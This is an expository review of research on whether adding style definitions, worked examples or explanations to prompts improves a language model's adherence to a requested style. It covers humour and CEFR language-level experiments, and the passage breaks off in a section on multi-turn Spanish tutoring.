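# Definitions, Examples and Explanations in the Prompt: How Far They Improve a Language Model's Adherence to a Requested Style

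## The three prompt additions and how their effect is measured

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, starting from text the user supplies, called the prompt. Many prompts ask for a style as well as a subject, such as a funny birthday message, a flowery description of a sunset, or an account of inflation for beginners. Models often return fluent text on the right subject but not in the requested style. The easiest response is to add more to the prompt, commonly a definition of the style, a worked example, or a worked example with an explanation of why it is right. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested all three additions on the same seven style prompts with the model GPT-3 in *Bounding the Capabilities of Large Language Models in Open Text Generation*.

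### What a style request asks for

Style adherence means how well a text shows the style the prompt asked for, regardless of whether its content is right. If the prompt asked for a funny birthday message, a hilarious one with the wrong date still has high style adherence. Anyone can check a model's answer about the boiling point of water against a reference, but a style request has no reference answer. Two messages can both be funny while sharing hardly a word, and a message can contain every necessary fact without being funny.

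Style requests also differ from rules that a program can check, such as "use fewer than fifty words" or "reply in a table". *MulDimIF* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses 9,106 requests built from such rules, covering keywords, format, language and length, and provides code that checks whether a response complies with each request. No such code exists for a tone or an intended audience, so *ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests the two kinds of instruction separately, with programs for the format rules and mostly language models as judges for the rest. Part of a style can be turned into a rule, such as "no exclamation marks", but a text that is meant to be funny can follow every rule of that sort and still not be funny.

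### The prompts

The table shows one invented request, for a notice in a deadpan style, with each addition. A zero-shot prompt contains only the instruction.

| Prompt | Text |
|---|---|
| Zero-shot | "Write a notice telling office staff that the coffee machine is broken. Use a deadpan style." |
| With a definition | "Deadpan writing is comic writing that reports absurd things in a flat, factual tone and never signals the joke." *Then the zero-shot prompt.* |
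| With a demonstration | "Here is a good response to a request for a deadpan notice about a broken lift: The lift is out of order. An engineer came on Monday, looked at it and left. The stairs remain open and go to the same floors." *Then the zero-shot prompt.* |
| With a demonstration and an explanation | *The demonstration above, followed by:* "This response is right because the comedy lies in the facts, while the wording stays that of an ordinary notice, with no pun and no exclamation mark." *Then the zero-shot prompt.* |

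A demonstration is an example request paired with a good response. A one-shot prompt contains one demonstration, and a few-shot prompt contains several. Prompts that ask for a real person's voice usually use samples of that person's writing as demonstrations, without the requests behind them. *Interpreting Style Representations via Style-Eliciting Prompts* (2026) reprints two such prompts from earlier research, one of which tells the model to adopt the samples' style without leaking their information into the new text.

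That warning reflects a general difficulty with examples. A model given only the lift notice could infer that deadpan writing is short, concerns building maintenance, or has to mention stairs. An explanation identifies which features matter. It can also accompany a rejected response to show what is wrong with it.

A model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and none of these additions changes them. When material in the prompt changes the output while the weights stay fixed, this is called in-context learning. Fine-tuning is further training that changes the weights. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (Gupta and Ishihara, 2026) describes the two as alternative ways to imitate individual writers, since one can train a separate version of the model for each writer or paste a few of the writer's texts into the prompt, which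 takes far less skill.

Interpreting older experiments also requires distinguishing base models from instruction-tuned ones. A base model only continues text, so it may follow the request for a notice with another request or the middle of an office memo. An instruction-tuned model has been further trained to follow requests. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) traces that practice to InstructGPT, which OpenAI trained on people's judgements of its outputs, and to ChatGPT, which brought the method to the general public in November 2022. A demonstration may help a base model simply by showing that a response should follow. An instruction-tuned model already responds, so the demonstration only needs to convey the style.

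### Ways of scoring style adherence

Human ratings come closest to measuring what a user cares about. Raters read the request and the text, then score how well the text fulfils the request. But they disagree considerably. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (Jalal-Kamali, 2026) cites earlier work in which human annotators judged responses with no answer key and reached an agreement of 0.49 to 0.54, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. With scores this noisy, an experiment needs many raters or many texts to distinguish a small gain from noise.

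In a blind pairwise choice, a reader gets two texts without knowing which prompt produced which, and picks the one that better shows the style. Most people find this easier than giving a number, and the blinding keeps their expectations about the prompts out of the result. But the result is only relative, a point that *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (Chang, Schnabel and colleagues, 2025) makes about rankings in general. A deadpan notice may win nine comparisons out of ten because the other notice is very poor.

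A model judge is a language model that rates texts or chooses between them in place of people, which makes it affordable to score thousands of texts. In *Explicit Style Extraction for Personalized Long-Form Text Generation* (2026), for example, the judge scores tone, syntax and other aspects of style from 1 to 5, and scores factuality and other aspects of task quality separately. However, scores depend on the judge. When Xu and colleagues had three models score the same responses, a tested model's pass rate varied by 7.1 percentage points on average and by up to 8.7, although the three judges ranked the tested models almost identically. Two prompts can therefore be compared fairly under one judge, but the difference between a score of 70% in one study and 75% in another may reflect only the choice of judge.

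Stylometry is the statistical study of writing style, usually to establish who wrote a text. A stylometric classifier turns each text into a list of numbers, measures the distance between two lists, and assigns the texts to the same author if the distance falls below a threshold. Gupta and Ishihara set their threshold at 0.2648 using product reviews written by people. The average distance was 0.1967 between two reviews by the same author and 0.3713 between two by different authors. They then gave six models three reviews by an ordinary reviewer and asked for a new one on another subject, repeating this for 100 reviewers. For five of the models, the classifier attributed the new review to the reviewer in no more than 3% of cases under either of two prompts. For Google's Gemini 3 Pro, it did so in 32.5% of cases overall.

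Much of that success may come from copying, which a stylometric distance alone cannot distinguish from imitation. Gemini's reviews contained about 700 exact matches with sentences in the samples under each prompt, including one that forbade copying. The reviewers' own texts had only 58 such matches with one another.

Automatic checks apply a fixed formula. The Flesch-Kincaid grade, for instance, estimates the school grade a text suits from its sentence length and the number of syllables in its words. Such checks need little computation and give the same result every time, but they measure only the attribute the formula covers. Chang and colleagues asked Meta's Llama-3.3-70B to change the reading difficulty of texts and gave no direction about formality. The texts that became harder to read also tended to become more formal. If difficulty had been the only measure, the changes would have counted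 as successes and this side effect would have gone undetected.

### The share of the gap closed

Experiments use different scales, and a gain of one point may be large on one and trivial on another. A common measure divides the gain by the room there was for improvement:

**share of the gap closed = (score with the addition − zero-shot score) / (reference score − zero-shot score)**

Suppose readers rate the deadpan notices from 0 to 10. The zero-shot notices average 4, the notices written with a definition average 6, and the reference is the top of the scale, 10. The share of the gap that the definition closes is (6 − 4) / (10 − 4), or one third. A share of 0 means the addition had no effect, 1 means it brought the text up to the reference, and a negative share means it made the text worse. The formula also works for distances, where lower is better, because the numerator and denominator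 both change sign.

The result depends heavily on the reference. If notices by professional comedy writers average 8 with the same readers and become the reference, the share of the gap closed rises from one third to a half, even though the model's text is unchanged. Human writing is a more realistic reference than the top of the scale, since readers seldom give full marks even to good human writing, but the choice of writers matters. In Gupta and Ishihara's data, two reviews by the same person lay 0.1967 apart across the whole pool, but only 0.1313 apart among the texts chosen for the experiment, whose writers were unusually consistent. The second figure is harder for a model to match. When the zero-shot score is already close to the reference, the divisor is so small that a chance difference can look like a large improvement.

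An average over several styles can also mislead by hiding that an addition helped only one of them. If six of seven style requests score exactly the same with and without the addition and the seventh rises from 1 to 8, the average gain is one point, just as it would be if every style had improved by one point. Only the separate scores show that a user who wanted any of the other six styles would gain nothing from the addition.

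### Three causes of failure

Whether an addition can help depends on why the model missed the style. *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable* (Vafa, Bentley and colleagues, 2025) divides the shortfall between the best possible output and the one a user gets into two parts. The producibility gap is the distance from the best possible output to the best the model can produce. The steerability gap is the distance from there to what the user gets. The steerability gap has two sources, an unclear request and a model that does something else by default. Together with the producibility gap, these make three causes.

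**The request was unclear.** The model may interpret "deadpan" differently from the user, or the user may not have stated everything they wanted. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) drew up 20 plausible requirements for each of three tasks and left some of them out of the prompt. In 41.1% of cases, the models, which date from 2024 and early 2025, met an unstated requirement almost every time. This was far more common for requirements about format (70.7%) than for those that apply only in certain situations (22.9%). Stating every requirement at once does not solve the problem, because adherence dropped by up to 19% as the prompt included more requirements.

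**The model can write the style but does not by default.** Running the same request many times tests for this. Chang and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, to change attributes such as formality and length, and kept whichever rewrite came closest to the target. The best of four attempts had a median error of 0.404, lower than the 0.429 for GPT-4.1, the strongest model on a single attempt. So the small model could produce good rewrites but seldom did. More detailed instructions helped it change the requested attribute by the right amount but did little to reduce side effects on other attributes.

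Vafa and colleagues found something similar with image-generating models. They showed people a picture that a model had generated and asked them to get the same model to reproduce it, so the model was known to be able to produce the target. The model often missed even when the request was clear enough. For 54% of first attempts, judges thought the user's words described the target better than they described the resulting picture.

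**The model cannot write the style.** In this case, no number of attempts produces a good text. Sampling can't prove this, since the next attempt might succeed, but a long run of failures on a clear request is strong evidence.

A definition can in principle clarify an unclear request, but it should change little if the model already associates the right things with a word such as "deadpan". A demonstration can also clarify the request, and it may also shift the model's default style, because in-context learning makes output that resembles the example more likely. An explanation has a narrower purpose, which is to keep the model from generalizing wrongly from the demonstration. None of the three should give a model an ability it lacks, which would require fine-tuning or a better model. A model that fails to imitate a private individual can seem to lack the ability when it actually lacks information,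 because it cannot infer how the person writes without samples.

### Frontier models in 2026

The most capable recent models rarely miss a style that a prompt states plainly. Jalal-Kamali gave 20 stylistic requests to six models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5, and every model complied with at least 18. Following several instructions at once remains much harder. Across the 14 models that Xu and colleagues tested, responses met 90.6% of individual judged requirements, such as keeping a persona, but individual models met all of a task's judged requirements in 53.0% to 76.5% of tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score, which may overstate its ability because it wrote those tasks and the test kept only the ones it could solve. The best model on format rules, Gemini 3.1 Pro, satisfied all of them in 48.4% of tasks. Neither test includes Claude Opus 5, which *From BERT to Frontier Agents*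 lists among the flagship releases of July 2026.

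## GPT-3 and seven style prompts: the first test of all three additions

Lu and colleagues published their experiment in May 2023. They used text-davinci-002, an instruction-tuned version of GPT-3 that newer models have long since replaced. Most of the study identifies the kinds of request that GPT-3 failed at. It then tests the three prompt additions as a possible remedy, but only on a small scale.

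### The prompts and the raters

Lu and colleagues took their styles from readers' advisory, the library practice of recommending books by features such as mood and pace. They used seven features: writing style (functional or flowery, for example), tone (the author's attitude to the subject), mood (the feeling the text gives the reader), characterization, pacing, plot and genre. For each style they wrote a plain base prompt, such as "Write a humorous passage about love", and then changed the wording or the subject to see whether either affected the result. Further prompts about length and format brought the total to 288.

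GPT-3 answered each prompt ten times at a temperature of 0.7. Temperature is a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses each word. Answers to the same prompt are nearly identical at a low temperature and vary more as it rises.

Three crowd workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk rated each output. They saw the prompt, the output and a definition of the style, and marked how far they agreed that the output fulfilled the prompt, from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). They also rated the prompt's difficulty from 1 to 10. All of them had passed a short qualification test, but their agreement on whether outputs fulfilled the prompt was only 0.31 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement beyond chance. Each prompt's score averages 30 ratings, which makes it much steadier than a single rating.

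It is harder to work out exactly how steady, because Lu and colleagues appear to have mislabelled their margins of error. They call these margins standard errors, which estimate how far an average may be off. But on a scale from −2 to 2, the standard error for ten outputs cannot exceed about 0.67, and some printed values are above 1. The values are almost certainly standard deviations, which describe how much single outputs vary around the average. Dividing them by the square root of ten gives standard errors of mostly 0.1 to 0.3. As a rule of thumb, a difference of less than half a point between two prompts may be chance.

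### Which styles GPT-3 missed

GPT-3 did well on most styles with nothing added to the prompt. The table gives some of the highest and lowest averages and one from the middle.

| Requested style | Average score (−2 to 2) |
|---|---|
| Inspirational tone | 1.77 |
| Bleak tone | 1.70 |
| Optimistic tone | 1.58 |
| Dystopian story | 1.57 |
| Happy mood | 1.41 |
| Angry mood | 0.72 |
| Ironic tone | 0.23 |
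| Passive-aggressive tone | −0.10 |
| Humorous tone | −0.11 |
| Comedy plot | −0.23 |
| Satirical tone | −0.80 |

The inspirational, bleak, ironic, passive-aggressive and satirical scores each come from a single prompt about love, while the other scores are averages over five or six prompts. Lu and colleagues suspect that GPT-3 handled the easier tones by drawing on a large stock of clichés, since its texts in those tones were often repetitive. Clichés can make a passage bleak or uplifting, but they help much less with satire or jokes, which depend on surprise or unstated meaning.

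Workers' ratings of the prompts' difficulty had almost no correlation with GPT-3's scores (−0.15). Workers considered a comedy plot easy to write and a dystopian story hard, but GPT-3 did better on the dystopian story.

Success also depended on the subject. Functional passages about writing a paper scored 1.67, while those about sunsets scored 0.27. In one of the sunset texts, GPT-3 praised the beautiful colours and the clear sky and then repeated the same two sentences. Passages meant to make the reader angry scored 1.20 when they were about humanity and 0.37 when they were about love. Stories about survivors overcoming a monster scored 1.33, while those about lovers overcoming one scored 0.37. Lu and colleagues suggest that GPT-3 may have relied on associations between particular styles and subjects, without a separate grasp of style. The larger differences support that reading, but some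 of the researchers' claims go too far. For instance, they write that GPT-3 cannot write ornately about writing a paper, although those passages scored 0.83, close to "somewhat agree".

Even the phrasing of the request mattered. "Write a flowery passage about writing a paper" scored 1.03, while "Write a passage with a flowery writing style about writing a paper" scored −0.13, though most people would regard these as the same request. The later test of the additions used only one prompt per style, so its scores reflect each prompt's subject and phrasing as well as its style.

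### Writing about the style instead of in it

When GPT-3 missed a difficult style, it often wrote about the style instead of writing in it. Asked for a passage about love with a humorous tone, it wrote that love is sometimes hilarious, mentioned awkward first dates and advised the reader to enjoy love's lighter side, but it included no joke. Asked for a comedy plot, it wrote about a couple who each secretly want to become a comedian. Other comedy plots featured comedy clubs and shows but weren't funny. Asked to make the reader angry, GPT-3 calmly explained that love can be a source of anger.

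Lu and colleagues saw this most often with the styles that scored worst, and they suggest that the model writes about a style when it cannot write in it. They did not test that explanation, and they chose the printed examples to illustrate it. Alternatively, GPT-3 may have been able to write something funnier but was more likely to follow the word "humorous" with sentences about humour. In that case a demonstration should help, because it shows a joke where GPT-3 would otherwise discuss jokes.

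The researchers and the raters sometimes disagreed about what counts as a failure. Lu and colleagues illustrate failed science fiction with a story about a future in which cats rule humans. But the raters gave science fiction about cats an average score of 1.50, the highest for any version of the science-fiction prompt.

### Lengths and formats

Lu and colleagues asked GPT-3 for an exact number of words, sentences or paragraphs and used a program to count the result. GPT-3 missed the number in 46% of outputs when asked for five, in 78% when asked for ten, and in all of them when asked for twenty, although it was often close. Vaguer requests worked better, but the texts written for "long" overlapped in length with those written for "short" about 20% of the time. Emails generally had the right format, though one in ten lacked a signature. Academic papers rarely had any sections. Later models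 follow countable rules much better but still make mistakes.

### The test of the additions

To test the three additions, Lu and colleagues took one base prompt from each of the seven features. These were their zero-shot scores:

| Prompt | Zero-shot score |
|---|---|
| A flowery passage about sunsets | 1.03 |
| A humorous passage about love | −0.50 |
| A passage about love that makes the reader feel fearful | 0.57 |
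| A story about lovers with indirect characterization (the reader infers what the characters are like) | 0.70 |
| A fast-paced story about lovers | 1.23 |
| A story about lovers with a tragedy plot | 1.60 |
| A historical fiction story about lovers | 0.77 |
| **Average** | **0.77** |

They then placed a definition, a demonstration, or a demonstration with an explanation in front of each request. The idea of adding an explanation came from Lampinen and colleagues' *Can Language Models Learn from Explanations in Context?* (2022). For the humour prompt, the versions looked like this:

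| Version | Text placed before "Write a humorous passage about love" |
|---|---|
| Zero-shot | None |
| Definition | "A humorous tone is a light, playful, and funny tone." |
| Demonstration | A request for a humorous passage about life, and a response to it. The narrator turns the proverb about lemons into a plan to sell lemonade in a rich neighbourhood, put the money into cryptocurrency and retire before thirty. Having failed to do this ten years ago, the narrator now writes jokes for a living. |
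| Demonstration and explanation | The same request and response, followed by two reasons why the response is funny: it gives a familiar proverb an unrealistic twist, and it describes an absurd plan in a deadpan tone. |

This definition gives little information. It explains "humorous" with the word "funny", which anyone who needs the definition would also need explained. The rest of the definition describes lightness and optimism, which GPT-3's failed attempts already had. The demonstration gives much more information, including a way to build a joke that the model could reuse, and the explanation describes that method in words.

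All three additions raised the average across the seven prompts, mainly by improving the humorous passage. Lu and colleagues still describe the results as "far below optimal" and point out that the expanded prompts are unnatural. Few people who want a funny paragraph will first write another one as an example. The study shows the gains only in a bar chart of the averages and gives no figures for them in the text.

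### How far one prompt can move the average

Because the gain came mainly from one prompt, the average could not have risen very much. The seven zero-shot scores add up to 5.40, an average of 0.77, and the top of the scale is 2, so the gap is 1.23 points. Suppose that an addition had raised the humour score from −0.5 to 1.0 and left the other six unchanged. This figure is hypothetical, but it shows the effect of averaging:

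- The humour score rises by 1.5 points, which closes 1.5 / 2.5 = 60% of the gap for that prompt.
- The average rises by 1.5 / 7 = 0.21 points, which closes 0.21 / 1.23 = 17% of the gap for the whole set.

Even if an addition raised GPT-3's humour score to a perfect 2, the average would rise by only 0.36 points, or 29% of the gap, and would still be far below the top of the scale.

The top of the scale is also a high standard to measure against, since no prompt in the study averaged more than 1.8, even for styles that GPT-3 handled well. If 1.8 is the reference, the hypothetical gain closes 21% of the gap instead of 17%. The study has no ratings of human writing that could serve as the reference.

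Lu and colleagues say that they preferred prompts with average scores for this set, yet −0.5 was among the lowest scores in the study. The humour prompt also had an outsized effect when they ran the seven prompts on smaller versions of GPT-3. The version with 6.7 billion weights did worse than the one with 1.3 billion, which they attribute to the larger model's extremely low score on that prompt.

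### Other explanations for the gain

The study's results show that the humour score could rise without any added information about humour. Changing one verb, so that the prompt read "Create a humorous passage about love", raised the score from −0.5 to 0.3, a gain of 0.8 points, or about twice its standard error.

Changing the temperature had an even larger effect. At 0.4 instead of 0.7, five of the ten humorous passages opened by saying that love can be a pain in the neck, and these averaged −0.13. The other five opened by saying that love can be quite funny at times, and averaged 1.4. All ten together averaged 0.64, which is 1.1 points above the score at 0.7 with the same prompt. That increase alone would close 13% of the gap in the set of seven. This shows how easily this particular score moved, although the ten passages were so alike that they amount to little more than two samples. Lu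 and colleagues warn that this lack of variety makes low temperatures hard to evaluate.

An experiment can control for this by also testing a version of the prompt with unrelated filler text of the same length. If the filler raised the humour score as much as the definition did, the definition's meaning could not be the cause. Lu and colleagues had no such control. They also describe only one demonstration per prompt, so it is unclear whether another joke would have worked as well as the one about lemonade.

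The definition raises a further problem because the raters saw the same one. A model told to be light and playful may produce text that matches the raters' instructions more closely without being any funnier, because the words in the humour definition that are easiest to follow are also the least important. This hardly matters for a style such as flowery writing, since a text that fits the definition has the style.

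Lu and colleagues report the effect of the additions only for GPT-3, though a demonstration might have helped other models more. They also ran the seven prompts on OPT, BLOOM and GLM-130B, three publicly available models that lacked GPT-3's training in following instructions. More than half of these models' outputs were degenerate, mostly in ways such as repeating the prompt, and were automatically scored −2, which pulled the averages down to between −0.94 and −1.41. Without those outputs, the averages were roughly 0 to 0.3, which suggests that much of the shortfall came from failing to respond at all, a problem a demonstration might have corrected.

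Lu and colleagues conclude that extra information in the prompt consistently improves performance on both stylistic and structural requests. All seven prompts in the test were stylistic, and neither the preprint nor the published version reports testing the additions on lengths or formats, so the study doesn't support the claim about structural requests. The gain also came mainly from one prompt, which makes "consistently" too strong.

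### Whether current models are funny

Models have improved a great deal since GPT-3, but humour is still difficult for them. Sakabe, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Capabilities of LLMs in Humor*, tested three models on oogiri, a Japanese comedy game in which players give a short, funny answer to a set topic. They took 200 topics from two websites where players vote for the best answers. Each model received the topic and a plain request for one funny answer, with no example. Four native Japanese speakers then rated how funny each answer was from 0 to 4, and the models rated the same answers. The table shows the human ratings beside those of GPT-4.1.

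| Answer | People's average rating | GPT-4.1's average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Human answer with the most votes | 2.56 | 2.64 |
| Human answer with an average number of votes | 1.91 | 2.60 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.80 | 2.95 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.62 | 2.90 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.50 | 2.79 |
| Human answer with the fewest votes | 1.23 | 2.46 |
| Serious answer by GPT-4.1 | 0.98 | 1.40 |
| Popular human answer to a different topic | 0.68 | 2.41 |

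People rated the best model's answers slightly less funny than an average player's and much less funny than the winner's. But the request for humour clearly had an effect. GPT-4.1's funny answers scored 0.64 points above its serious ones, which is 41% of the gap between a serious answer and the winning human one. The models fell furthest short of the winners in what Sakabe and colleagues call empathy, meaning how far readers recognise the situation and the feelings in it. Empathy was also the quality most closely related to funniness in people's ratings. The models date from the first half of 2025, and the results may not carry over to their successors or to humour in other languages.

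The right-hand column shows that a model judge is a poor guide here. GPT-4.1 rated all three models above the winning human answers. It also rated answers to the wrong topic at 2.41, only slightly below the winners, although people found those off-topic answers the least funny of all. The correlation between human and model ratings of funniness ranged from 0.17 to 0.27 across the three models.

People disagree about jokes too, which limits how well any judge can do. In *HumorGen* (2026), three people compared 60 pairs of jokes without knowing their source. All three agreed on only 31.7% of the pairs, compared with about 25% if they had chosen at random. A model judge matched the consensus on 58.3% of the pairs. Guessing would match about half, and with only 60 pairs the difference could be due to chance.

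*HumorRank* (2026) is more favourable to model judges. It ranks nine models by having other models choose the funnier of two texts, and two judges produced nearly the same ranking (a rank correlation of 0.889, where 1 means identical order). But two judges can share a bias, as the three in the oogiri study did when they overrated answers to the wrong topic. *HumorRank* also compares model and human choices on difficult pairs, and found that models agreed with people about as often as people agreed with one another. That may not be a high standard, given how little the people in *HumorGen* agreed.

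### Whether examples make them funnier

The closest recent counterpart to the 2023 test found no benefit from either examples or a description of humour. In *HUMORCHAIN*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-5 to write funny captions for pictures. One prompt contained only the request, another added examples, and a third referred to four theories of humour. These theories cover similar ground to the definition GPT-3 received, but in far more depth. According to one, people laugh when they notice that something does not fit and then find a way to make sense of it.

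People compared the captions in pairs, with 300 comparisons for each pair of prompts. When the alternative was a caption from the plain request, they preferred the one written with examples 50.5% of the time and the one written with the theories 49.8% of the time. The margin of error is nearly six percentage points, so a small benefit could have gone unnoticed, but a large one is unlikely.

The annotators also judged single captions as funny or not:

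| Prompt | Captions that people found funny |
|---|---|
| Request only | 41.2% |
| With examples | 41.8% |
| With theories of humour | 36.2% |
| With both | 39.4% |

The examples closed 1% of the gap to a score of 100%, while the theories widened it by about 9%. The examples made the vocabulary of the captions less varied, but they didn't make the captions any funnier.

Zhang and colleagues used these prompts as baselines for their own method, so they had little reason to look for the best possible examples. Some of their other comparisons are also hard to reconcile. The full version of their method beat the plain request in 69.5% of comparisons, and a simpler version beat it in 85.0%, yet the full version beat the simpler one in 74.5%. This inconsistency suggests that the ratings were less reliable than one would expect from the number of comparisons. Still, the pairwise choices and the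 ratings of single captions both show almost no effect from examples, which is stronger evidence than either measure alone.

The difference from GPT-3 may be due to the type of mistake each model makes. GPT-3 often wrote about humour when asked to be humorous, and a demonstration could correct that by showing what a funny response looks like. A model that already attempts jokes needs to write better ones, and an example of a good joke about one picture may not help much with the next picture. No study has tested this explanation directly, and writing captions for pictures is a different task from writing passages about love.

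Filtering the captions helped more in the same study. Zhang and colleagues trained a small model on people's judgements of captions and used it to reject the weaker ones. People had found 45.1% of the captions in the test set funny, compared with 67.0% of those the small model accepted. The model accepted only 36.5% of the test set, so a user would have to generate nearly three captions for each one kept. Three general-purpose models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Haiku, did not work as filters on the same captions. They classed between 88% and 96% of the captions as funny, and people found fewer than half of those funny.

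## Definitions: writing for a stated language level

The GPT-3 experiment defined humour with little more than the word "funny", so it was a weak test of what definitions can do. Language levels allow a better test because they have official written definitions and a program can estimate the level of a text. The Common European Framework of Reference for Languages (CEFR), published by the Council of Europe in 2001, divides ability in any language into six levels, from A1 for beginners through A2, B1, B2 and C1 to C2 for the most advanced. Each level is defined by what a learner can do. An A1 reader, for example, can understand "familiar names, words and very simple sentences".

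These definitions describe readers, but a model that has to write for those readers needs a description of the text. Malik, Mayhew and colleagues (2024), in *From Tarzan to Tolkien*, therefore reworded them and added details about vocabulary. Two of their prompts for an A1 story looked like this:

| Version | Content of the prompt |
|---|---|
| Level name only | A request for a short story with a given plot, and the instruction to "make sure that the generated text is at the A1 level" |
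| Level name and description | The same request, with a reminder that A1 writing uses familiar names and very simple sentences, like those on posters or in catalogues. A list of suitable vocabulary follows: the 1,000 most frequent spoken words, proper nouns, and words for everyday topics such as greetings, travel and shopping. |

### What the description adds to the name

Malik and colleagues gave three models the plots of 50 short stories and asked them to write each story at a randomly chosen level. The models were GPT-4 and two much smaller ones, Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, with 7 billion weights each. A scoring program then rated each story from 1 (A1) to 6 (C2). The error is the square of the distance between that score and the target, so a story one level off has an error of 1 and a story two levels off has an error of 4. The table gives the average errors.

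| Prompt | GPT-4 | Llama-2-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No level requested | 3.66 | 3.23 | 3.89 |
| Level name only | 0.57 | 2.76 | 1.68 |
| Name and description of the level | 0.39 | 1.84 | 1.20 |
| The same, with an example text at that level | 0.39 | 2.05 | 1.30 |
| Descriptions of all six levels | 0.34 | 1.67 | 1.31 |
| The same, with an example text at the requested level | 0.28 | 1.53 | 1.19 |
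| The same, with an example text at every level | 0.30 | 1.86 | 1.58 |

A model that always wrote halfway between B1 and B2, whatever level was requested, would have an average squared error of about 2.92, because the six levels lie 2.5, 1.5 or 0.5 from that midpoint. Given only the level name, such as "B2" or "A1", Llama-2-7B did hardly any better, so the name gave it almost no usable information. Adding the description clearly improved its results. GPT-4 did well with the name alone.

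With the prompt that names the level as the zero-shot baseline, the description closed 32% of the gap to a perfect score for GPT-4, 33% for Llama-2-7B and 29% for Mistral-7B. Each gain is at least three times its standard error. But these percentages use squared errors, which make the gains look larger. Measured in levels, GPT-4's typical error fell from 0.75 to 0.62 and Llama-2-7B's from 1.66 to 1.36, and the description closed only 15% to 18% of the gap for each model.

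The expert-written example texts added little. Adding an example to the description of the requested level improved none of the models, and the slight increases in error for the two small models could be chance. When the prompt described all six levels, the version with an example had lower errors, but it also repeated the description of the requested level, so the example may not be the reason. Including an example for every level made the prompt about ten times as long as the one with a single description, and Mistral-7B's errors were almost the same as with the level name alone.

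Fine-tuning did more for the small models than any prompt. Malik and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on 2,000 stories that GPT-4 had written from the prompt with one description, which lowered its error to 0.81. Further training that rewarded low error brought it down to 0.39, the same as GPT-4. This last step trained the model on the same score used to evaluate it, so some of the gain may reflect quirks of the scoring program more than the needs of learners.

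### Why a description helps in one study and not in another

A 2025 study by Benedetto and colleagues seems to contradict these results. *Alignment Drift in CEFR-prompted LLMs for Interactive Spanish Tutoring* (Almasi and Kristensen-McLachlan, 2025) reports that their study also found that 7B models struggled to write at a stated level, but that details about the framework did not help. Almasi and Kristensen-McLachlan note that the two earlier studies used older models than their own, and they do not resolve the disagreement.

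An earlier experiment helps to narrow down the reasons, because it used one of the same models as Malik and colleagues. Imperial and Tayyar Madabushi (2023), in *Flesch or Fumble?*, gave six models the openings of existing texts and asked them to write stories for A2 readers. They added information one piece at a time and used a classifier to count how many of the stories were at A2. These are the results for two of the models:

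| Prompt | Llama-2-7B | Longform-T5 |
|---|---|---|
| No level requested | 28% | 54% |
| "A2 learners" | 56% | 65% |
| The same, naming the CEFR | 64% | 63% |
| The same, with a description of A2 | 62% | 81% |

The description did not help Llama-2-7B here, but the same model gained a good deal from the descriptions that Malik and colleagues wrote, so differences between models cannot fully explain the conflicting results. The choice of model still matters within a single study, because Longform-T5, a model trained to write long texts from instructions, gained 18 percentage points from the same description that did not help Llama-2-7B.

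Imperial and Tayyar Madabushi described A2 text in one sentence, as having basic sentence patterns and a limited amount of explicit information. The description doesn't specify which words an A2 reader knows. Malik and colleagues gave a range of word frequencies for almost every level, which provides a model with more definite guidance.

The story openings came in equal numbers from texts at every level from A2 to C2, so four out of five were harder than the requested A2. A model that continued in the style of a harder opening would miss A2, whatever the description contained. Malik and colleagues supplied only a short plot summary, which gives a model much less style to imitate. They also requested all six levels, so their average includes levels where a description may be more useful than it is at A2.

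Imperial and Tayyar Madabushi marked each story right or wrong, with no credit for a near miss. ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-3.5 at the time, scored no more than 13% with any prompt, mostly because it wrote at B1, one level too high. Added information did bring its writing closer to the target when they asked for second-grade reading difficulty and measured the result with the Flesch-Kincaid formula. The average grade fell from 8.8 with no level given to 5.2 when the prompt named the grade, stayed at 5.2 when it also named the formula, and fell to 4.6 with a description. None of these averages would count as a success, but the description closed about a fifth of the remaining distance to Grade 2.

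A model can also score well on a classifier without following the request. FlanT5, a model with only 250 million weights, was rated A2 in 85% of cases when the prompt mentioned no level. The classifier was trained on texts from A2 to C2 and had no A1 category, so it would have had to rate even the most elementary writing A2 or above.

The two studies also trained their scoring programs on different texts. Imperial and Tayyar Madabushi used reading passages from Cambridge English exams. Malik and colleagues used two other collections. They found that a scorer trained on any one of the three collections did poorly on the other two, probably because the people who labelled the texts understood the levels differently. The same story could therefore pass as A2 in one study but not in the other.

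The word-frequency bands raise a further doubt about the larger gain. Malik and colleagues' scoring program counts how many of a story's words fall into various frequency bands, and their descriptions tell the model which bands to use. The descriptions therefore give the model part of what it is scored on, much as the GPT-3 raters' instructions repeated the definition in the prompt. Malik and colleagues defend their scorer by comparing it with one trained on all three collections, and the two scorers' results correlated at 0.977 on GPT-4's stories. But the second scorer differed in its training texts, so the comparison does not show whether word frequency deserves so much weight.

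In their test, thirteen volunteers read pairs of stories and picked the one that needed more advanced English. The further apart in difficulty the program had placed the two stories, the more often the volunteers agreed with it. This gives some support to the program's ranking of stories from easy to hard, but the volunteers did not judge whether an "A1" story would suit an A1 reader.

Wording and scoring seem the most likely reasons for the conflict. Separating their effects would require testing both kinds of description with both kinds of scorer on the same stories. If Llama-2-7B can gain from one description and not from another, it is less surprising that Benedetto and colleagues' similar models reportedly did not gain from a third.

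### How long the instruction lasts

A language tutor has to keep to the student's level through a whole conversation, not just one response such as a story. Almasi and Kristensen-McLachlan tested whether four models with 7 to 12 billion weights could do this in Spanish. They used a system prompt, which a developer places before a conversation and the model receives again with every message. In it, they instructed the tutor to limit its grammar and vocabulary to A1, B1 or C1 and gave the level's official description, listing what a student should be able to do after completing it.

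The same model also played the student, with a separate system prompt and conversation history. Each conversation began with the student saying "Hola" and ran for nine turns. Almasi and Kristensen-McLachlan simulated 30 conversations per level with each model, 360 in all, and measured only the tutor's messages.

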